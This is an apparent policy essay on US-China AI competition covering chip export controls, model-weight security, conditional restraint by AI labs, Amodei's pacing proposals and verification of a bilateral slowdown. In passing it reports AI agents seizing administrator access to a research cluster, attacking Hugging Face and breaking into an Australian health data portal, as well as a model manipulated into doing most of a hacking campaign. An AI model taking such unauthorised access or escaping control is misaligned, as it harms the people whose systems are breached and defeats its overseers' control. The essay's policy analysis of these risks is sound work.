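Export controls work because frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make. The American rules, which date mainly from October 2022, also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Other controls cover the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate in 2025 that this equipment gives the United States its most durable leverage. Chhabra argued that a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but that it is exceptionally hard to build a full set of chip-making tools at home.

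The controls do not fully block China's access to AI chips. According to Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, a compliance failure at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, gave Huawei millions of advanced chips. Chinese factories can still buy older lithography machines if they promise not to use them for advanced production, and some industry experts say these machines can make Huawei's AI chips. Smugglers move chips through front companies and third countries. A Chinese developer can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing anything.

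Distillation requires only a model's answers, and it saves the follower much of the trial and error behind the original. American companies can make this harder by checking who their customers are, looking for accounts that seem to be collecting training data, and hiding the model's full reasoning. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies worldwide that are majority-owned from China. This rule stops only customers who are honest about their owners, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. Hiding a model's reasoning also harms safety, because outside researchers can no longer study it.

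Restricting access can also prevent misuse. Chhabra described a 2025 attack in which hackers used Claude, without needing to steal the model, to target about 30 organisations. They manipulated it into doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers.

Stealing the weights gives a rival the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief avoids the cost of training and can remove the safeguards, but still needs chips to run the model, so chip controls limit what the thief can do with it.

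### American chip policy in late 2026

In late 2026 Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell chips to China, but it could apply to sell the H200, one generation older. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had refused nearly all such applications until January, when it began to consider them case by case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages, that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States.

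Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries, could buy 150,000 each, and Alibaba could buy 75,000. The Pentagon, however, lists both Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales.

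Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The BIS tables, dated 11 May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so the delay does not seem to have come from a lack of effort in Washington. Beijing was also restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first H200s under Chinese import licences, but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping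 the H200 to China.

Congress wants tighter rules, and Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes at least four bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced processors to prevent smuggling. The Match Act would press allies to tighten controls on chip-making equipment, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the renting of chips over the internet. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and leave H200 sales to case-by-case review.

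Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China anyway, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop a president from allowing sales in exchange for concessions from China. Chung thinks this is a real risk, because the Trump administration has already agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule against affiliates of blacklisted companies in return for China suspending its controls on rare earths.

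The same day, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told Scott's committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, something he had long denied. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a federal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Megaspeed later did not want Nvidia to inspect some of the chips in its data centres, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says that Nvidia follows the rules but cannot control where its chips go after a sale. The testimony leaves little doubt that smuggling happens, but it does not show how many chips are involved.

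### How well laboratories can protect their models

RAND's 2024 study of model-weight security, which Parrack cites, distinguishes five levels of protection. A developer at the first level can keep out amateurs, one at the third can withstand criminal gangs and many attempts at theft by its own employees, and one at the fifth can defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The study counted 38 distinct types of attack. It concluded that the fifth level was not yet achievable and that reaching it would take years and require help from the government's security agencies. As early steps, it recommended that companies keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and prepare for disloyal insiders.

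The study is more than two years old, and laboratories have improved their security since. But in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and outside reviewers later found more flaws in its systems. Agents already inside a company's network have an easier task than foreign spies, but a company that can't keep its own models from taking over a cluster is unlikely to be ready for a determined intelligence service. For now, the American lead depends partly on China not making an all-out effort to steal it.

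### Whether controls are the best lever

Chhabra called access to chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. AI development needs energy, talent and compute, and he thinks China is meaningfully behind only in compute. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. *Global Compute and National Security*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says governments can control chips more easily than ideas because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. For example, OpenAI could not keep the idea behind its o1 model from DeepSeek for more than a few months.

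Estimates agree that the United States has an advantage but differ widely on its size. Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many, which implies a 400-fold advantage in new computing power. The forecast for Huawei that Anthropic cited in May 2026, 4% of Nvidia's output, implies only a 25-fold advantage. The two comparisons cover different years and companies, but that is unlikely to explain a 16-fold difference. Even if the advantage is only 25-fold, China can't yet make enough chips to replace the ones it is unable to import.

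Controls delay a dangerous ability rather than keep it from China for good. CNAS reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. A developer with 1/R of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's present models, without any more chips, after

8 × log₂ R months

At R = 9, that is about 25 months. The actual gap between American and Chinese models is much shorter, partly because Chinese developers also learn from American ones. If an American model posed a new danger, a government that relied on controls alone would have at most about two years, and probably much less, to prepare for a Chinese model that posed the same danger.

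Critics think the controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are meant to slow. The Cairo Review's 2025 *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Chinese companies will depend less on foreign chips as domestic production grows. It estimates that the controls and the disruption around them have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would have funded research. CNAS supports controls but warns that relying on them too heavily could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. It also notes that China's state chip fund has close to $100 billion.

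Nvidia also argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. Nvidia earns money from these sales whether or not the dependence lasts. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have lobbied the White House to remove or soften the measures in the defence bill. Chung replies that a sold chip is a permanent gain for the buyer. He would prefer that American companies rent computing power to Chinese customers, because they could cut off access in a crisis.

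The evidence on self-sufficiency so far favours supporters of controls. China started its chip fund in 2014, eight years before the 2022 controls, and in 2026 it restricted imports of chips that the United States was willing to license. China evidently wants its own industry whatever the United States sells. Controls probably strengthen that wish, and they give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. But if the forecast Anthropic cites is right, Huawei will fall further behind in 2027.

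This could change in the 2030s. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a Chinese chip industry that takes ten years to catch up will be too late to matter much for the first such systems. If transformative AI takes fifteen years, the United States may have given up both chip sales to China and the leverage that came with them.

### Distrust

More seriously, the Cairo Review argues that controls make the world less safe. Safety rules cannot work globally without China, and the United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences. The article also warns of a Chinese move against Taiwan. It proposes direct talks about AGI and suggests building trust by easing controls on chips that run finished models.

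Chinese officials and experts make similar complaints. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the government's reaction when Congress moved in July to put export controls into the defence bill. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reported comments to the state-run Global Times by Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University. He said that Washington's concern with containing China could push safety aside, and that AI governance should not become a tool for preserving one country's advantage. In the same article, the industry analyst Ma Jihua said that the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress. Xi Jinping sounded less confident in April 2025, when he admitted that China lacked "key core technologies".

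Xin's argument is reasonable, even though state media have an obvious reason to oppose the controls. If an American company asks a government to slow down for safety and also says it will keep that government's country behind, the government will suspect that the safety request is a way to keep it behind. Trump and Xi still agreed in 2026 to share information about AI dangers while the controls were in force, so distrust has not ruled out all cooperation. The Cairo Review understates the security case for the controls when it describes China's leading AI companies as having little or no connection to the military. The Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models.

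Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model shows how both sides could be right. When competitors can see who is ahead, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0.5, controls that raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 make the leader's AI 80% safe instead of 60%. If they also raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 50%. In this model, controls make AI safer only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which is larger, but the model suggests preferring measures that add a lot to the lead and little to enmity.

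### Who would spend the extra months

Even a control that slows China only creates an opportunity to be careful. In testimony, Chhabra never proposed using any of the lead to slow down, but did recommend that developers test models before release and publish the results, which would take little time. Scott supports tighter controls because, as he told the hearing, "Losing this race is not an option." President Trump has ruled out slowing down.

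Export controls on chips could also speed up American AI. When chips are scarce, an American lab may buy the ones that Nvidia can't sell to China and use them to develop its next model sooner. The American lead would then grow both because China slowed down and because America sped up, but researchers would have less time to make that model safe.

Amodei is the best example of someone willing to use the lead over China to slow down. In September 2026, he asked for both tighter controls and slower development. His proposal matters because it connects the two. Without that connection, controls are a policy for competing with China, and their supporters should not count them as a safety measure. Such controls still keep open the option of slowing down, which would have some value if a serious accident changed opinions in Washington.

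### Why security attracts both camps

At the December hearing, Scott spoke of a race the country had to win, while Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to rein in "unlimited development" of AI. But both agreed that advanced chips should not reach China. Warren said she had not met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

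Agreement is even broader on protecting model weights, which provokes China less than a trade restriction does. Aschenbrenner wants security to protect a lead gained by moving fast, while Parrack wants it to protect a lead that the country is using to move more cautiously. People who worry about misuse want to keep dangerous models away from criminals and careless developers. They can all support better security without settling whether China is racing to superintelligence or how soon AGI will come.

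Isolated networks, strict limits on access and alarms for unusual data transfers make it harder for a spy to break in and for a misbehaving AI system to escape. OpenAI's escaped agents and a foreign thief would exploit some of the same weaknesses, so fixing those weaknesses reduces the risk of losing control of AI and protects the lead over China.

The consensus weakens as the measures get more demanding. Restricting who can copy the weights is a small burden, but researchers work more slowly on an isolated network, and at RAND's highest level a laboratory would have to give up a good deal of convenience and perhaps some speed. Advocates of open weights object for a different reason. The Cairo Review calls for the whole industry to publish its models eventually, because secrecy keeps other governments from knowing how close a company is to AGI, and a government that guesses wrong may act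 rashly. A laboratory can reduce that danger while still guarding its weights and methods if it publishes what its models can do and how they performed in safety tests.

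## Company promises that depend on rivals

A company practises unilateral restraint when it slows down regardless of what its rivals do. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, when it suspended some of its training while other companies carried on. Under conditional restraint, a company slows down only if its rivals do too, or only while some other stated condition holds, such as having a comfortable lead.

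Companies prefer to slow down only if their rivals do too, because this lets them keep their place in the market and because a shared hazard shrinks much more when everyone slows down. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But a company gives up little by making a conditional promise. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can carry on forever while saying they are willing to stop. Such a promise is more meaningful if outsiders can tell when the condition has been met and if the company works to bring it about.

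The Next Web reports that on 5 June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown but did not pause on its own. Four days later the company released Claude Fable 5, which scored highest on every major benchmark.

### What the written policies say

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards a model needs once its abilities in areas such as biology or hacking become dangerous. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to remain more protective than the rival.

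The clause is reasonable for misuse. Criminals can choose the least protected model, so once a rival has released a dangerous one, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent fewer attacks. The clause is much harder to defend for loss of control, because each company's agents can escape independently, so a careless rival is no reason for OpenAI to be less careful. If two companies each have a 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

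Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would delay models that could cause a catastrophe. In early 2026 Anthropic made that promise depend on its lead over rivals. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, it will now hold such models back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The headline goes further than this wording, which allows Anthropic to race if it believes it lacks a significant lead but does not commit it to racing.

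The argument for the change is that stopping alone lets careless companies catch up. But the new promise lapses when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. It may rarely apply, because the race is usually close by Amodei's own account. He wrote in November that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

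A company can also make restraint depend on its own safety work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had moved some teams to other work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning. This kind of condition is easier to trust than one about rivals, because the company can meet it on its own and outside evaluators can check whether it has.

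### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. He asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

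Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead is shorter than that, so his plan cannot rely on American companies alone.

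The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
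3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company had brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture by the end of November. Evaluators cannot make a company slow down, but they can make conditional restraint more credible, because a company that will wait only if its rivals do needs to know whether they are waiting.

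*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed with the essay within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington then dismissed the idea as a hoax. The chief executives who agreed risked little, since the steps that would slow them down still needed a deal or a law.

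The July open letter from nearly 1,400 technology employees is conditional too. The signatories ask the government to act but do not commit to stop work themselves, and they cannot bind their employers. By September the companies had adopted the letter's word, "pacing", but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

### The antitrust obstacle

Even though so many chief executives agreed, antitrust law may discourage them from signing a deal among themselves. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release stronger models before June, their customers would have fewer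 models to choose from, and a prosecutor could call the three companies a cartel.

A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept public safety as an excuse for suppressing competition.

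The law still allows each company to slow down by its own decision, and it allows companies to jointly ask Congress for a rule that binds them all. Agreeing on common testing methods is also much safer legally than agreeing on a common timetable. A private agreement on speed raises the greatest legal difficulty, though it is the kind of conditional restraint that would help most. Even a public offer to stop if a rival stops could look like an invitation to collude.

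Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle, but companies can also use it as an excuse. A company that wanted an agreement could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. Congress could also remove the problem by requiring the delay, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

### The White House accord

The government brought the companies together on 29 September, when six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as attending the meeting. The accord calls for four layers of protection for frontier models: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The controls include protection against AI systems gaining access nobody meant to give them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary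 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it is only "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and the White House was considering giving the framework legal force.

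The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the audits were thorough and their results public, a company could at least learn whether its competitors kept their promises. But the president used his influence to get the companies to accept inspection and did not ask them to slow down.

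### What Anthropic is holding back

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked Congress for a law based on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
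- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The essay also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. One was a six-week delay in starting to pretrain a future model, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wants to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Some news reports confused the steps, and Johnson wrongly reported that the company was delaying the release of its latest model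 by six weeks.

Anthropic is also holding back finished models, but it has not set a fixed date for releasing them. Amodei wrote, in a passage Johnson quotes, that "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. He added that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

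Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. Constantin reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have expected the delays to cost the company much. That could be because caution reassures customers, or because the delays are small.

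On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

### Too weak?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates how much the waiting periods would delay two milestones. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

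| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining achieves much less. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous abilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

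Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gives a higher figure for the 14-day wait and still finds it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before people lose control, so the waits add up to 84 days. This assumes that no progress happens during a wait, but researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes research k times as fast, a wait of w days really costs

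w × (1 − 1/k) days

If k is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays a developer by less than five days, and six such waits delay it by four weeks. The formula also implies that the more each model speeds up research, the longer the delay from each wait. The rule therefore has the merit of slowing developers most when AI is improving itself fastest.

Häggström mainly objects that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if his competitors have to as well. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Scott Alexander opposes. Defenders of staying in the race answer that a company that stops will lose the talent and influence it needs to persuade others, and that a pause over a specific danger is more convincing than one over a general fear.

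Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race in order to teach them standards he considers woefully inadequate. Recruits may persuade a competitor to adopt a practice that takes little effort, but they are less likely to persuade it to delay its work by six months.

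### Who should set the pace, and for whom?

Other critics do not want Anthropic to decide what pace is safe. Days before the company's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants a government agency to be able to block models and lengthen the waiting period. Lifland expects officials to make contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but he trusts them more than companies judging their own products.

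Some investors suspect that such rules would protect the market leaders. If every American company waits equally long, the one in front stays in front, and Anthropic was at or near the front when Amodei made his proposal. But according to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller ones could keep catching up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would probably ask for the opposite. The suspicion justifies reading any bill closely, but it is a poor reason to reject a waiting period.

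How much slowing down would help China depends on the measure. Delaying pretraining by two or three days would barely affect a lead of several months. But if a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days delayed every American company by 3.5 to 5 months, it would more than erase a three-month lead and would use up about half of a nine-month one, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei answers the objection that slowing down helps China by saying the United States has other ways to hold China back, and he supports three of the export-control bills before Congress.

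Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same shortage of time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown in both countries.

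## Agreements with China and how to check them

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would fall behind by being careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubts that this can happen. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, as quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. To meet his objection, an agreement would have to bind both countries, let each check on the other, and ensure that neither gains by cheating.

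Whether cheating pays depends on the chance of getting caught in time. Suppose a secret breach is worth G to the cheater if nobody notices, and costs the cheater P if the rival finds out soon enough to respond. Cheating is unprofitable if the probability of timely discovery is above

G / (G + P)

If a country would gain 30 from undetected cheating (G) and lose 10 if caught (P), the checks have to catch cheating more than 75% of the time to deter it. If P is 30, they have to catch it more than half the time. But neither country can make P as large as it likes, because the obvious response to a breach is to start developing AI again, which is dangerous for both.

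Some cooperation, such as reporting accidents or explaining how models are tested, needs no such checks because it doesn't slow a country's AI development. Everything that Washington and Beijing were known to have agreed on by early December 2026 was of this kind.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little else followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026.

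When Xi visited the White House in September, the United States and China named their planned AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, and the two countries would also set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

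If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick explanation through a channel like this could stop Beijing from retaliating. But a government can only warn others about what it knows. China Central Television's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health agency's data portal in June. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. For most of that time, a hotline would have been useless. The channel will work only if companies monitor their own systems and report quickly to their governments.

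It is also unclear whether the channel is running. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said on the same programme in early October that he understood it was, but on 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Trump's position has been unclear. Hours before the September talks, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The Chinese foreign ministry said that at the meeting he called for more dialogue and stronger cooperation on AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). A week later, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), he rejected such cooperation while announcing the American companies' voluntary accord.

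Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the meeting would advance the Dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is not clear whether the Dialogue held its session by the end of November or whether the countries have exchanged any testing methods.

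The only result on AI that Bessent announced afterwards concerns weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. In one version humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other they must take part in launching any "major military operation". The difference is large, because a ship's automatic missile defence would break the first rule but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the rule will work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, since a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

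The principle is still worth having. In September CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an AI system wrongly indicated that there was nuclear material on board. An officer reviewed the intelligence just in time.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

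### China's rules and official position

China has had binding national rules for generative AI since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. Providers must keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They would therefore not have covered an accident like OpenAI's, which happened in an internal test.

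The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025, comes closer to the worries of Western safety researchers. It discusses the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and includes preventing loss of control among its principles, but companies are not legally required to follow it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments that covered testing their models for dangerous behaviour. Few leading laboratories had published any results by 2025, so outsiders cannot tell how well the companies keep these commitments.

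Officially, China wants both openness and control. In the foreign ministry's account of the September meeting, Xi said the two countries should learn from each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that people must keep AI under control. He had made the same point about control at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded.

Before that meeting, a post by China Central Television set out two conditions for talks. The countries should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules also bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of the second condition. The US government has restricted the release of some American models but exempts Chinese open-weight ones from its review, and a law in Illinois will require independent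 audits from 2028. The first condition is harder to satisfy. Each government could use the label "competition" for whatever it wants to keep, and Chinese experts use several definitions of "loss of control".

The think tank argues that the talks depend on self-interest rather than trust. The Communist Party probably believes it can control its own laboratories, so it has more to fear from an American company that rushes out a dangerous model. This is plausible, but that fear gives China a reason to want American restraint, not necessarily to accept limits itself. A better test of Beijing's intentions would be whether it lets foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

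The Center for American Progress also wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control, and thinks the United States might gain from publishing some of it even if China did not. If Chinese developers used the methods, their models would be less likely to escape human control. Publishing would not slow American laboratories, but it would help competitors somewhat, because a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful.

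### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

To agree on slowing down, the two countries need something they can measure. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an agreement based on the compute used in training. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and ensure that new chips went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to get around. People could keep using existing models.

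Counting new chips is the easiest part, because a handful of factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to find. Smuggled chips leave no reliable records, and a government might stockpile chips before signing or refuse to declare those at military sites. Even a small error could matter. If a country had a million chips and inspectors missed 5% of them, 50,000 would go uncounted, and Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take between 10,000 and 100,000.

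Monitoring equipment inside the data centres would have to distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing trade secrets. A country might find a way to fool it, or its rival might suspect that it had. Inspectors could then demand to see everything the chips were doing. As a last resort, the owners could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but then nobody could use them for permitted work either. A developer might also avoid the monitors by splitting one large training run among many small clusters.

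Hostile powers have inspected each other before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived next to one in Utah. They could watch what came out of the gate. A trained model can leave a building over a cable, so AI inspectors would have to watch the chips rather than the product. They would also learn things that their own country could use in a war against the one they were inspecting. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check an agreement can threaten a country's security.

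Reports from companies, interviews with researchers and ordinary spying can reveal work that uses few chips. Only a few people can advance the frontier, so Barnett thinks it might be hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But a secret project won't need to recruit them if AI systems can do the research themselves.

Several imperfect checks can together be good enough. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of catching a breach in time, the chance that at least one does is 78%, just above the 75% needed in the example above. But the methods are not really independent, because a hidden data centre would escape the chip count, the monitors and the inspectors. Spies and informants would therefore be especially important.

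### When governments can no longer stop

Barnett worries most that governments may decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the ability to do so. Limits on compute work only while dangerous models need a lot of it, and better methods keep reducing the amount. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. In two years, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 at the lowest rate and 28 at the highest. No inspector could find every cluster of 28 chips.

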